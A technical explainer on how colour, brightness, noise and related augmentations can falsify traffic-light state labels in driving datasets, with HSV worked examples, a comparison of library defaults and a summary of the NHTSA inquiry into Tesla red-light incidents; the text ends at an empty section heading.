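# Image augmentation that keeps the meaning of traffic lights: colour, brightness, noise and normalisation in driving data

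## Why colour is the label of a traffic light, and what augmentation assumes

Image augmentation creates more training images for a vision model from existing ones. Software randomly alters a picture by mirroring it, cropping it, brightening it, shifting its colours or adding noise, and the model trains on the altered copy with the label that an annotator gave the original. The practice is routine because labels cost money and altered copies cost almost nothing. It suits driving especially well because low sun, rain, dusk and headlights occur on the road in more combinations than any collection of photographs can hold.

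Augmentation assumes that the label is still true of the altered picture. This holds for most things on a road, but it can fail for a traffic light, because the signal state (red, amber, green or off, with any arrow) is what matters, and it depends mostly on the colour that the software has just changed.

### The condition behind the practice

*Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation* (2018) gives the usual procedure as a function on pairs:

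(x, y) → (f(x), y)

Here x is the image, y its label and f a random alteration, such as a change of brightness. The label passes through untouched. That is a description of what the software does, and the software does it whether or not y is still correct. For y to be correct, the alteration T has to meet a further condition:

y(T(x)) = y(x)

where y(·) stands for the label that a competent annotator would give to the image in the brackets. An alteration that meets the condition is label-preserving. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) treats this as a central requirement of almost all augmentation practice, and needs a version of it to derive mathematical guarantees about how well a trained model generalises.

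A probabilistic definition suits traffic lights better, since some pictures of them are unclear even before they are altered. *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) calls an alteration A label-invariant if P(y|x) = P(y|A(x)) for every image x, meaning that the alteration does not change the probability of any label given the picture. Suppose glare makes a lamp 70 per cent likely to be red and 30 per cent likely to be amber. A label-preserving alteration must keep both probabilities the same, not just keep red the likelier label. If an alteration does change the probabilities, the paper limits the weight placed on requiring a model to treat the original and altered images alike.

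The probabilistic version also explains why "red" is the wrong label for a red lamp that software has turned green, even though the edit cannot change what the lamp was doing when the photo was taken. The model receives only pixels, and a real green lamp will eventually produce much the same pixels as the edited one. A training set that pairs those pixels with "red" therefore gives the model the wrong label for that green lamp.

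Whether the condition holds depends on the task. *Data Curation with Deep Learning [Vision]* (2018) uses the textbook example of telling cats from dogs, where changing the brightness or colour leaves the label correct. The same is true of recognising a car, but turning a red light green makes the label wrong if the model must read the light's state. If the model only has to find traffic lights, the label stays correct. COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, labels them this way, with a single "traffic light" class and no state. Problems start when a team reuses colour settings that worked for finding objects to train a model that must also read the state.

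*A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls an alteration's ability to keep the label its "safety", and notes that safety can depend on magnitude. In its example, a small vertical shift leaves the object in view, but a large one pushes it out of the frame. The same applies to colour: a red lamp stays red after a hue shift of three degrees, but not after one of 120. Colour jitter, which randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast within set ranges, can therefore be judged safe or unsafe only for a specific range and task.

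*Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) calls it unrealistic to assume that every transformation keeps the label of every image, and reports that many real augmentation strategies break this assumption. It proposes the weaker assumption that transformations may ruin an image but almost never turn it into an image of another class. For example, a picture of a plane may become an indistinguishable "garbage" image, but it is very unlikely to become a picture of a car. This is sensible for planes and cars, which differ in many details that no single operation can exchange. Traffic lights break even the weaker assumption, because red and green lamps can share the same outline and housing, and a hue shift alone can turn one colour into the other.

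### Colour as numbers

An ordinary colour image stores the strengths of red, green and blue (RGB) in each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255. RGB suits screens, but it is awkward for describing colour because a bright red and a dark red can differ in all three numbers. Augmentation software therefore often converts the image to HSV, which stands for hue (an angle on the colour wheel from 0 to 360 degrees), saturation (the purity of the colour) and value (its brightness). Red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, blue at 240 and magenta at 300.

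To convert, scale R, G and B to run from 0 to 1. Let M be the largest of the three, m the smallest, and C = M − m. Then:

- V = M
- S = C / M (and 0 for black)
- H = 60° × (G − B) / C, if red is the largest channel; add 360° if the result is negative
- H = 60° × (2 + (B − R) / C), if green is the largest
- H = 60° × (4 + (R − G) / C), if blue is the largest

When C is 0, the pixel is grey and has no hue. Otherwise, the formula divides one difference between channels by another. Multiplying all three channels by the same factor, or adding the same amount to each, therefore doesn't change H, as long as no channel is clipped at 0 or 255.

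Suppose a pixel from a red lamp has R = 230, G = 40 and B = 30. Then C is 200 on the 8-bit scale, so H = 60 × 10/200 = 3 degrees, with saturation 0.87 and value 0.90. Adding 120 degrees to the hue and converting back gives R = 30, G = 230 and B = 40, the same three numbers in different channels. Saturation and value are unchanged, and the new pixel is an ordinary green with no sign of damage. Subtracting 60 degrees from the original hue gives R = 230, G = 30 and B = 220, a strong purple.

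### What makes a lamp red

RGB values depend on the camera, so engineers define signal colours by chromaticity, which is the colour of light apart from its brightness. Two coordinates, x and y, give its position on a chart that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted in 1931. Light of a single wavelength lies on a horseshoe-shaped curve, and every mixture lies inside the curve or on the straight line that joins its ends. White is near x = 0.33, y = 0.33.

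In the United States the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) writes the purchase specifications for signals. ITE's *LED Traffic Signals* names the LED Circular Signal Supplement as the latest for round lamps, with no update under development. The supplement, which dates from 2005, confines red to a small patch at the far end of the horseshoe. A lamp is inside the patch if

0.290 ≤ y ≤ 0.308 and y ≥ 0.953 − 0.947x

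with the horseshoe curve itself closing the remaining side. Consider a lamp at x = 0.70, y = 0.298. Its y lies between the two limits, and 0.953 − 0.947 × 0.70 comes to 0.290, which is below 0.298. The lamp passes. The room for error is small, since the whole patch is only 0.018 high in y. Amber and green have patches of their own, none of the three touches another, and most of the chart, including all the purples, belongs to no round vehicle signal.

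Europe has a different standard for signal heads, CEN's *EN 12368:2024* (2024), which covers red, yellow and green lights of 200 and 300 millimetres and replaced a 2015 edition. A data set with images from several continents therefore contains lights built to different specifications.

Converting a lamp's chromaticity to sRGB, the standard colour space of most image files, gives its pixel values. For the lamp at x = 0.70, y = 0.298, the conversion gives negative amounts of green and blue, because the LED is a purer red than any sRGB screen can show. Software sets the negative amounts to zero, which leaves pure red at a hue of 0 degrees. The same calculation puts the middle of the ITE amber patch near 31 degrees and the middle of the green patch near 160. Red and amber are therefore close on the colour wheel, and green is far from both. A real camera's values differ from these ideal figures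 because of its sensor, exposure and white balance (the scaling of the channels that makes grey surfaces look grey).

For human viewers, the chromaticity patches work regardless of lamp type. In *Luminous Intensity for Traffic Signals*, Bullough, Boyce and colleagues (1999) showed 30 people single points of light against a bright artificial sky and asked them to name each one as red, yellow or green. The lights were LEDs and filtered halogen lamps, all within the ITE boundaries. At the same luminance and nominal colour, the share of correct answers did not differ between the two technologies. The viewers saw no housing or second lamp, so they had to rely almost entirely on colour.

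### The other cues, and when they fail

Drivers and vision models usually have cues besides colour for telling a traffic light's state. If those cues were always present, a wrong colour in a training image would matter less, because the image would still contain enough information to recover the true state.

Position is the best of these cues. In a vertical housing, red is normally at the top and green at the bottom, which is how many colour-blind drivers tell them apart. There are exceptions, such as the signal on Tipperary Hill in Syracuse, New York, which has green on top. In a horizontal housing, the order depends on the country: red is on the left in the United States and on the right in Japan. A single flashing beacon has no order. At night the housing can be too dark to see, so the camera records a glowing disc with nothing to show whether it is the top or bottom lamp.

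An arrow's shape shows which direction the signal applies to, but it doesn't distinguish stop from go, because a red left arrow and a green left arrow have the same outline. Geometric alterations are not automatically safe. Mirroring an image keeps every colour intact, but it turns a left arrow into a right arrow and moves red to the other end of a horizontal housing.

In video, the order in which the lights change can help a system identify them. Amber follows green, and in Britain and Germany red and amber shine together just before green. A model that learns from single photographs cannot learn this order.

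The 1998 ITE recommendations reproduced by Bullough and colleagues set a different minimum intensity for each colour of 200-millimetre LED lamp: 133 candelas for red, 267 for green and 617 for yellow. A yellow lamp at its minimum is therefore more than four times as intense as a red one at its minimum. In a photograph, though, exposure, distance, dirt and viewing angle all change the recorded brightness, so few annotators would use it to label a lamp.

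Distance weakens most of these cues together. Bullough and colleagues sized their test lights to match a 200-millimetre signal at 100 metres, which they take as the minimum distance at which an urban driver needs to see a signal clearly. At that distance, a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree field of view records the lamp as a disc just over three pixels wide. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels across, as many training pipelines do, reduces the lamp to about one pixel, which is too small to show an arrow. The lamp's position within its housing may still be visible, since three lamps in a column span several pixels, but only in daylight and against a contrasting background. Otherwise, the light's state has to be read from the colour of a few pixels.

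A real vehicle may also carry a map of where traffic lights are, but the map cannot show whether a light is red at this moment.

### Two ways for a label to fail

The purple pixel and the green pixel in the worked example above are both wrong under the label "red", but in different ways, so they need different remedies.

In a *state swap*, the altered image shows another valid signal state. A red lamp may now look green, the 31-degree hue shift may have turned it amber, or heavy darkening may have made it look off, which is also a valid state. The original label is now false, but anyone who knew what the software had done could correct it. If the label is not corrected, a state swap is the more dangerous error, because it trains the model to predict "red" for pixels that real green lamps produce.

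With *no valid state*, the altered image shows something no real traffic light does, such as a purple lamp. The label "red" no longer fits, and neither does "amber", "green" or "off", so changing the label to another class in the list won't help. This is the "garbage" image of the 2017 work, except that here the picture can be sharp and otherwise normal. Real lamps seldom look purple, so the direct harm is smaller, but training on such images still does indirect harm because it rewards the model for ignoring hue (this is called invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes).

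The line between the two is not always clear. Careful annotators might give either label to an orange halfway between red and amber, so a probability for each label is more informative than a single class. Position can also conflict with colour. If software turns the top lamp of a clearly visible vertical housing from red to green, the green light is in the red position, and an annotator who trusts position will disagree with one who trusts colour. A distant lamp at night creates no such conflict because its position in the housing isn't visible, so nobody looking at the picture could tell that it had been red.

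### What a misread signal can cost

On 7 October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that drives the car under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. These totals cover cars that entered opposing lanes as well as cars that ran red lights. In six of the crashes, a Tesla with the system engaged entered a junction against a red signal and collided with other vehicles; four of the six caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report allege that cars failed to stay stopped at a red light, failed to stop fully, or failed to detect and display the correct signal state. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a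 letter to Tesla dated 3 December, lists 62 complaints, 14 reports from the agency's mandatory crash-reporting scheme and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer two of the questions, about Tesla's own tests and its changes to the system. The case was still a preliminary evaluation at the start of September 2026 and had led to no recall, according to a Chinese news article, 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

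No public finding links any of these events to augmentation, and NHTSA's summary and letter do not mention training data. In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how the system perceived each signal state before a crash, whether that perception was accurate and whether it conflicted with map data. 新浪网 reports that investigators suspect the system's decisions more than its recognition of the lights, because some cars came to a full stop at red and then drove on. NHTSA records such stops but does not draw that conclusion from them. The stops do not rule out a recognition error, since a system can read a lamp correctly on the approach and misread it a few seconds later.

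## How hue and channel changes turn red into amber, green or purple

Whether an altered lamp is still red depends on where red ends on the colour wheel. The legal chromaticity regions are hard to apply to photographs because converting pixels back to chromaticity requires knowing the camera. A driving data set from September 2026 provides more practical boundaries, defined in HSV and checked against human labels.

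### A ruler from a driving data set

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, annotated 416,119 frames of Waymo driving footage. People pointed out the objects that matter to the driver, a segmentation model traced their outlines, and a short HSV rule worked out each traffic light's state from the pixels inside its outline. The rule looks only at bright pixels (a value of at least 150 out of 255), or at all of them if fewer than ten are bright. It detects a colour when at least ten pixels, making up at least 0.5 per cent of those examined, meet these limits:

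| State | Hue in degrees | Minimum saturation (out of 255) | Minimum value (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 320 to 360 and 0 to 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Yellow | 40 to 100 | 25 | 120 |
| Green | 100 to 190 | 40 | 40 |

The paper gives hue on a scale of 0 to 180, which is common for 8-bit images because 360 does not fit in one byte. Each step is two degrees, so the table above doubles the paper's figures. The red and yellow ranges overlap between 40 and 50 degrees. No traffic light state includes the blues, violets and magentas between 190 and 320 degrees.

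The rule's label matched the human label for 97.81 per cent of 11,318 lights. The rule correctly identified at least 97 per cent of red lights and of green lights in each of three batches. Yellow lights were the main source of error, with only 42 per cent identified in one batch and 59 per cent in another. These errors barely affect the overall score because yellow lights are rare. The figures for the first batch imply that only about 100 of its 5,300 lights were yellow, so a rule that never labelled a light yellow could still have scored about 98 per cent on that batch.

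Bao and colleagues also tried looser limits for yellow on that batch. The rule then found 87 per cent of the yellow lights, but 94 per cent of the lights it labelled yellow were other colours, many of them red, and overall agreement fell to 73.47 per cent. They kept the strict limits and had people label the yellow lights.

This is a labelling rule for one set of cameras, not a measure of what people see or what the law allows. Its red range extends to hot pink and its green range to cyan, so a lamp can stay within either range and still look wrong to a driver. The border between red and yellow is set so that even the middle of the ITE amber patch, near 31 degrees, counts as red, which may be one reason the rule misses so many yellow lights. The rule also does not use the lamp's position in the housing, and it cannot classify a distant lamp that covers fewer than ten pixels. Its advantage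 is that anyone can apply the same fixed boundaries to every operation.

The examples below use three pixels: a red (230, 30, 25) with a hue of 1.5 degrees, an amber (255, 180, 0) at 42.4 degrees, and a green (0, 230, 153) at 160 degrees. The amber pixel already lies in the overlap between red and yellow.

### Rotating the hue

Hue rotation adds the same angle δ to the hue of every pixel and leaves saturation and value alone:

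H′ = (H + δ) mod 360

The software usually draws δ at random, with equal probability, from a range of −a to +a. If a is 180 degrees, the new hue is equally likely to be anywhere on the wheel, whatever the lamp's original colour. The chance of landing in a range is then just the width of that range divided by 360:

- red: 90/360, or 25 per cent
- green: 90/360, or 25 per cent
- yellow: 60/360, or 17 per cent
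- no signal range: 130/360, or 36 per cent

These add up to 103 per cent because of the overlap. A red lamp therefore leaves the red range three times out of four but is always labelled "red", so hue does not predict the label in these images.

A narrower range affects the three colours very differently. With a at 18 degrees, the red pixel ends up between 343 and 20 degrees, well inside the red range. The green pixel ends up between 142 and 178 and stays green. The amber pixel can land anywhere from 24 to 60 degrees, and it drops out of the yellow range whenever δ is below −2.35. The probability of that is

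(18 − 2.35) / 36 = 0.43

About 43 per cent of the shifted copies of this amber lamp therefore count only as red. Another 28 per cent stay in the overlap, and the remaining 29 per cent are clearly yellow.

At the bottom of that range the pixel is (255, 103, 0), a strong orange that many people would hesitate to call red. So although 43 per cent cross this rule's boundary, the share that would mislead a driver is probably smaller.

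### Scaling the saturation

Saturation scaling multiplies S by a factor and keeps hue and value the same. Halving the saturation of the red pixel gives (230, 130, 128), a salmon pink whose hue is still 1.5 degrees. Raising saturation also leaves hue unchanged, even when S reaches its maximum.

Reducing saturation can still remove a lamp's colour. Ultralytics, the company behind a widely used version of the YOLO object detectors, varies saturation by up to 70 per cent by default, multiplying it by a factor between 0.3 and 1.7. At a factor of 0.3, the vivid red pixel still has a saturation of 68, above the rule's minimum of 50. A paler red lamp, with an original saturation below 167, can fall under the minimum and then has no detectable colour, although its label is still "red". Ultralytics gives a good reason for varying saturation, which is that a red road sign looks vivid in sunshine and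 faded in fog. Lamps fade in fog too, so moderate desaturation produces images that a real camera could have taken.

Desaturation also makes the hue more sensitive to small channel changes. When red is the largest channel and blue the smallest, changing green by one unit moves the hue by 60/C degrees, where C is the gap between the largest and smallest channels. For the amber pixel, C is 255, so one unit moves the hue by 0.24 degrees. Scaling by 0.3 reduces C to about 77, and one unit then moves the hue by 0.8 degrees. Later noise or rounding therefore shifts the hue more than three times as far.

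Some software adds to the saturation instead of multiplying it. *HueSaturationValue*, an operation in the popular open-source augmentation library Albumentations, shifts saturation by up to 30 units either way. Adding can tint colourless pixels, whereas multiplying leaves a saturation of zero unchanged. White has zero saturation and no real hue, but software has to store some number for the hue and normally stores 0, which is red. Adding 30 to the saturation therefore turns pure white (255, 255, 255) into a pale pink (255, 225, 225).

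Ultralytics briefly used addition too. Yasin (2025) restored multiplication in March 2025 in *ultralytics 8.3.83 Revert saturation and value augmentation to relative shift* because the results looked more natural. The code still contains a line that keeps pure white from changing colour.

### Adding to one channel

Adding to only one channel changes the hue. Suppose software adds 150 to the blue channel of the red pixel. The result is (230, 30, 175), and since red is still the largest channel,

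H = 60 × (30 − 175) / 200 = −43.5, or 316.5 degrees

This is purple, which is outside every signal range, so the image matches no valid state. The rule is lenient enough that the lamp still counts as red after an addition of 138, though most people would call it pink by then.

Adding the same 150 to green gives (230, 180, 25), with a hue of 45 degrees. This is a state swap, because the pixel now looks much like the amber one, differing by only 25 units in red and 25 in blue. The kind of label error therefore depends on which channel changes.

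Few teams would use shifts as extreme as 150, but a tiny shift is enough to move amber out of the yellow range. Subtracting 11 units from its green channel, about 4 per cent of the channel's scale, gives (255, 169, 0), which has a hue of 39.8 degrees, just below that range. The change is hard to notice when looking at the whole photograph.

Other operations change the channels unequally without adding a constant. Albumentations has a tone-curve operation that remaps brightness with a random S-shaped curve. By default all three channels share one curve, but an option draws a separate curve for each. The curves leave 0 and 255 fixed, so only the amber pixel's green channel changes. With the option on and the strength at its default, the formula in the documentation gives this pixel a hue below 40 degrees about one time in ten.

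### Shuffling the channels

Channel shuffling puts the three numbers of every pixel in a new order. There are six orders, including the original:

| New order | Red pixel becomes | Amber pixel becomes |
|---|---|---|
| R, G, B (no change) | red, 1° | amber, 42° |
| R, B, G | red, 359° | magenta, 318° |
| G, R, B | green, 119° | lime, 78° |
| B, R, G | green, 121° | green, 162° |
| G, B, R | blue, 241° | violet, 282° |
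| B, G, R | blue, 239° | sky blue, 198° |

Reordering the colour channels leaves saturation and value unchanged. Two of the six possible orders turn a red lamp into a clean, bright green. One turns amber into a green with a hue of 162 degrees, almost exactly the middle of the ITE green patch.

Channel shuffling is more common than its effect on lamps would suggest. Torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch machine-learning framework, includes it in *RandomPhotometricDistort* alongside changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and applies each with a probability of one half. This function and Albumentations' *PhotoMetricDistort* both follow the recipe of SSD, an early object detector. If all six channel orders are equally likely, the shuffle alone turns one in six copies of a red lamp green and another one in six blue.

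The recipe is also used in software for multi-camera systems, which are usual on self-driving cars. NVIDIA's *Source code for accvlab.dali_pipeline_framework.processing_steps.photo_metric_distorter* (2025) shuffles channels with a default probability of one half and applies the same order to every view to keep the cameras consistent. If the model reads traffic lights, all the cameras show the same wrong colour, so comparing views cannot reveal the error.

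Ultralytics offers only one channel reordering, which swaps red and blue and is off by default. Its stated purpose is to prepare models for software that stores channels in the opposite order. The swap turns a red lamp blue and changes the green example pixel to (153, 230, 0), a lime with a hue of 80 degrees, which falls in the yellow range.

### Inversion and greyscale

Inversion replaces each channel value v with 255 − v, as in a photographic negative, and rotates every hue by 180 degrees. The red pixel becomes (25, 225, 230), a cyan at 181.5 degrees, which counts as green under the rule. The green pixel becomes a pinkish red at 340 degrees, which counts as red. Full inversion therefore swaps stop and go if only the lamp is considered. Amber turns blue, at 222 degrees. A person would notice that the rest of the picture was a negative, with a black housing turned white, but a model given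 a small crop around the lamp has much less evidence of the inversion.

Solarisation is a partial inversion that is harder to spot. The version in Albumentations inverts only channel values above a threshold, which by default is half of the maximum, so a dark housing stays dark. The three lamps change as follows:

- Red (230, 30, 25) becomes (25, 30, 25), nearly black, and the lamp looks off.
- Amber (255, 180, 0) becomes (0, 75, 0), a dark green that the rule counts as green.
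- Green (0, 230, 153) becomes (0, 25, 102), a dark blue that matches no state.

Greyscale conversion removes hue altogether. Ultralytics' *Enhance Your Dataset to Train YOLO26 Using Albumentations* gives the usual formula:

grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

In greyscale, the red pixel has a value of 89, the green 152 and the amber 182. These values differ, but brightness is poor evidence of the light's state, so only the lit lamp's position in a visible housing can still justify the label.

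Greyscale can also enter a training run unnoticed. Ultralytics converts 1 per cent of images to grey whenever the Albumentations package is installed, even when all the ordinary augmentation options are set to zero. So few grey images are unlikely to do much damage, but a team that wants no colour changes has to remove the package or supply its own list of operations.

### What the libraries do by default

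Torchvision, Albumentations and Ultralytics all now change hue by adding to it. Torchvision's *adjust_hue* shifts the hue channel cyclically, and the hue factor in Albumentations' *ColorJitter* is additive. Ultralytics multiplied the hue up to version 8.3.78.

Multiplying hue angles can change similar colours by very different amounts, because the zero point on the colour wheel is arbitrary. Reds at 2 and 358 degrees look almost identical, but when both angles are multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, the first moves by at most one degree while the second can land almost anywhere on the wheel. At the small default setting, neither moved far. If a team raised the setting in an old version and saw that most of its red lamps stayed red, the same setting would produce much larger changes after an upgrade.

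Tools also use different units for hue, which can cause confusion. Torchvision and Ultralytics express hue shifts as a fraction of the full circle, so 0.05 means 18 degrees. The *HueSaturationValue* operation in Albumentations uses steps of two degrees on 8-bit images, so 20 means 40 degrees. Roboflow, an online service for preparing image data, uses degrees in its *Hue Augmentation*. The same angle can still produce different colours, because NVIDIA approximates hue rotation with a faster linear calculation on the RGB values.

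The table converts the defaults to degrees and shows how often each example pixel leaves its own range when the hue shift is applied.

| Operation | Default hue shift | Red leaves red | Amber leaves yellow | Green leaves green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch ColorJitter | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ultralytics YOLO training | ±5.4° | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| PyTorch RandomPhotometricDistort | ±18° | 0% | 43% | 0% |
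| Albumentations HueSaturationValue | ±40° | 0% | 47% | 12.5% |
| Albumentations ColorJitter | ±180° | 75% | 83% | 75% |

The YOLO training default runs on every colour image. RandomPhotometricDistort and the two Albumentations operations change the hue of about half the images, so halving their percentages gives the share of all training copies.

The two operations named ColorJitter are the most dangerous pair. By default, torchvision's version leaves hue unchanged, while Albumentations' can shift it to any point on the colour wheel. If a team moves its code from torchvision to Albumentations and keeps the name and the default settings, one red lamp in eight will get a hue in the green range. The example code in the Albumentations documentation limits the shift to ±0.1, or 36 degrees in either direction.

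Ultralytics sets the hue shift to 0.015 by default in training, but the underlying RandomHSV class defaults to 0.5, so a programmer who calls the class directly without arguments also gets shifts across the whole hue wheel. Its Albumentations guide includes sample code for custom training that adds a hue shift of up to 40 degrees. Ultralytics notes that the standard YOLO augmentations stay active, so the two shifts can add up to about 45 degrees.

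According to DarkMark's *Data Augmentation*, the original YOLOv3 configuration set hue to 0.1, or 36 degrees either way, nearly seven times today's YOLO default.

Amber limits the size of the shift in every row of the table where hue changes. The amber pixel can move only 2.4 degrees in its more sensitive direction before it leaves its own range, compared with 30 degrees for the green pixel and 41 for the red. The software draws one shift for the whole image, so every lamp gets the same shift.

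The figure of 2.4 degrees depends on where the rule starts yellow. If the border is instead halfway between the ideal ITE red at 0 degrees and the ideal amber at 31, an 18-degree jitter moves a lamp of that amber across the border about 7 per cent of the time, and the red example pixel across in the other direction about 11 per cent of the time. These errors are rarer than under the rule, but they still swap red and amber, while green remains more than 100 degrees away.

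## How brightness, contrast, noise and normalisation change or erase a lamp's colour

Brightness, contrast, noise and normalisation are not meant to change hue, and many teams treat all four as safe augmentations. Brightness and contrast changes are largely safe, as long as no channel clips.

### One rule for hue

Hue stays the same when software replaces every channel value v with av + b, using the same positive a and the same b for all three channels. The channels keep their order, and (G − B) / C in the hue formula becomes a(G − B) / (aC), where the a cancels.

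Van de Sande, Gevers and Snoek (2009) reached the same result in *Evaluating Color Descriptors for Object and Scene Recognition*, which compares ways of describing colour under changing light. They also show that scaling each channel separately does not preserve hue.

Brightness and contrast both fit the rule. The code of PyTorch multiplies all three channels by one factor to change brightness, then cuts the results to the valid range. For contrast it mixes the image with a single grey level m, the mean of its greyscale version, as a copy of the code at the package host Gemfury shows:

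v′ = cv + (1 − c)m

Here c is the contrast factor, so a = c and b = (1 − c)m. For a red pixel (230, 30, 25) in an image with m = 100, halving the contrast gives (165, 65, 62.5), whose hue is still 1.5 degrees. The rule preserves only hue, so saturation falls from 0.89 to 0.62.

### Clipping

The rule fails as soon as one channel hits 255 and the others keep rising. An orange-red pixel (250, 120, 60) has a hue of 19 degrees and almost no room left in its red channel:

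| Brightness factor | Pixel after clipping | Hue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | (250, 120, 60) | 19° |
| 1.45 | (255, 174, 87) | 31° |
| 1.70 | (255, 204, 102) | 40° |
| 1.93 | (255, 232, 116) | 50° |
| 2.20 | (255, 255, 132) | 60° |
| 4.25 | (255, 255, 255) | none |

At 1.45 the pixel's hue matches the middle of the ITE amber patch, and at 2.2 the pixel is plain yellow. The operation swaps the lamp's state even though it has no hue setting.

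The same change on the V channel of HSV has a different result. V stops at its maximum while hue and saturation do not change, which gives (255, 122, 61) at a hue of 19 degrees. This is equivalent to scaling all three RGB channels by 1.02, the largest factor that keeps every channel within 255. Ultralytics varies brightness in this way. This makes the image somewhat less realistic, because the scene gets much brighter and the lamp hardly does, whereas a real camera would have overexposed the lamp.

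Clipping pulls a colour towards yellow, cyan or magenta, depending on which two channels are largest, and finally towards white. Green lamps drift towards cyan at 180 degrees, which still counts as green under the HSV limits of the previous section. Amber drifts towards pure yellow. Reds with clearly more green than blue are at risk, and many real red lamps look slightly orange on camera. The vivid red pixel (230, 30, 25) stays red when multiplied by 2.2, becoming (255, 66, 55) with a hue of 3 degrees, because its green and blue values are both small and nearly equal.

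Saturation can also make lamp colours indistinguishable outside augmentation. Imatest's *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022) describes an image in which red and yellow lights looked the same because the red channel had saturated, either in the camera or in later processing. RCCB sensors, common in cars, replace the green filters with clear ones (C) that pass all visible light, and software calculates green as G = C − R − B. If the recorded red value is too low, the calculated green value is too high.

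Imatest proposes scoring a lamp as red by R − G − B and as yellow by G + R − B − |G − R|, then choosing the colour with the higher score. It has not tested these equations experimentally and warns that they fail when any channel saturates. Suppose a lamp has R = 300, G = 40 and B = 20, so C = R + G + B = 360. Red scores 240 and yellow 60. If only the red channel is capped at 255, then G, calculated as C − R − B, rises to 85. Both scores are then 150, so the equations cannot distinguish red from yellow.

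### Gamma curves

A gamma curve raises each channel value, scaled to between 0 and 1, to a power γ. A power below 1 brightens the image and a power above 1 darkens it. Kornia, another image library for PyTorch, applies the power and then multiplies by an optional gain. With a gain of 1, no value clips, because 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. Gamma can still change the hue, because a power is not of the form av + b. It changes the middle channel by a different proportion from the largest, and the middle channel determines the hue.

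The orange-red pixel's hue moves from 19 degrees to 24 with γ = 0.5 and to 11 with γ = 2. With the same two settings, the hue of the amber pixel (255, 180, 0) moves from 42 degrees to 50 and 30 respectively, so darkening by gamma pushes amber towards red. Gamma changes only the amber pixel's green channel, because red is already at its maximum and blue is at zero. A γ of 1.17 is enough to lower the hue below 40 degrees, where the yellow range begins.

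Gamma also matters because image files already contain a similar curve. As Nguyen explains in *Introduction of the color spaces and color augmentation techniques*, linear RGB values are proportional to the light on the sensor, while the sRGB values in most files have gone through a nonlinear function, which is close to a power of 1/2.2. Doubling the light therefore multiplies all three stored values by roughly 2^(1/2.2), or 1.37, and the rule for hue still applies approximately. Multiplying the stored values by 2.2 corresponds to between five and six times as much light, which is a large change of exposure even though a setting of 2.2 doesn't look extreme.

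### Overexposed cores and dark lamps

A camera that exposes for a dark road often overexposes the lamps. The centre of the lamp turns yellow or white, and the red or green remains only in a ring around it. Siogkas, Skodras and Dermatas (2012), in *Traffic Lights Detection in Adverse Conditions Using Color, Symmetry and Spatiotemporal Information*, call this the blooming effect. In the CIE L\*a\*b\* colour space, a\* is positive for reds and negative for greens, but they found red lamps whose centres had negative a\*.

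In the clipping example, the red lamp can measure as green because its yellow end point, (255, 255, 132), has an a\* of about −16, which is on the green side of the scale. Siogkas and colleagues repaired the lamps by adding the b\* coordinate, which is positive for yellow, and by filling the remaining holes in night images. The repair puts red and yellow on the same side of the scale. This suits a detector built to separate red from green, and their test left out yellow lights, but a system that must recognise amber cannot use the repair.

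Since the halo keeps the lamp's colour, software can also read the colour there. *Citizen Science to Assess Light Pollution with Mobile Phones* (2022) measured the colour of street lamps in volunteers' photographs by cropping each lamp with its halo, dropping every pixel with a saturated channel, and averaging the rest. Human checkers agreed with the resulting colour in all 698 photographs that had passed a manual check, and in 79.4 per cent of the full set of 1,389. The volunteers pointed their phones straight at the lamp, but a traffic light 100 metres away may have a halo only one pixel wide.

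Strong brightening destroys that evidence. At a factor of 2.2, every pixel with a red value above 115 clips, so the burnt-out core spreads into the halo. Darkening doesn't restore the colour. A white core (255, 255, 255) at half brightness becomes grey (128, 128, 128), whereas a camera with a shorter exposure would have recorded red. Software that enhances night images has the same limit. *Unified Low-Light Traffic Image Enhancement via Multi-Stage Illumination Recovery* (2025) reports that headlight glare can stay saturated after illumination correction, and its method needs a separate module for it.

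Some driving cameras avoid clipping by taking two exposures. The stereo camera in *Robust and Accurate Object Velocity Detection by Stereo Camera for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses a long exposure for objects and lanes and a short one for lights and signs, and keeps them separate because merging them into one compressed image loses information. A*STAR's *Helping driverless cars see red (and green and amber)* (2019) describes a system that finds candidate lights in the dark frames and reaches an average recognition accuracy above 96 per cent. Heavily brightening such short exposures in training reintroduces the clipping.

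Underexposure can change a lamp's hue because pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. At a twentieth of its brightness, the amber pixel is (12.75, 9, 0). Rounding to the nearest whole number gives (13, 9, 0) and a hue of 41.5 degrees, while dropping the fraction gives (12, 9, 0) and a hue of 45 degrees. At this brightness, changing green by one unit shifts the hue by about 5 degrees. *Color Models in Image Processing* (2025), a review, describes hue as unreliable at low intensity and at low saturation.

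Heavy darkening can also make a lamp count as off. Under Bao and colleagues' brightness minimums, this happens to amber when the brightness factor falls below 0.47, to red below 0.35 and to green below 0.17. Human annotators tolerate more darkening because they compare the lamp with its surroundings, which have darkened too.

There are still good reasons to vary exposure. *LightFormer* (2023), a model that predicts whether a car may proceed at a junction, failed on distant signals in both dim and very bright light. In one example of each, it predicted "pass" for a movement that had to stop. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the model fails, but errors of this kind are dangerous. Test tools such as *TigAug* (2025) imitate exposure faults.

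### Fixed constants and per-image statistics

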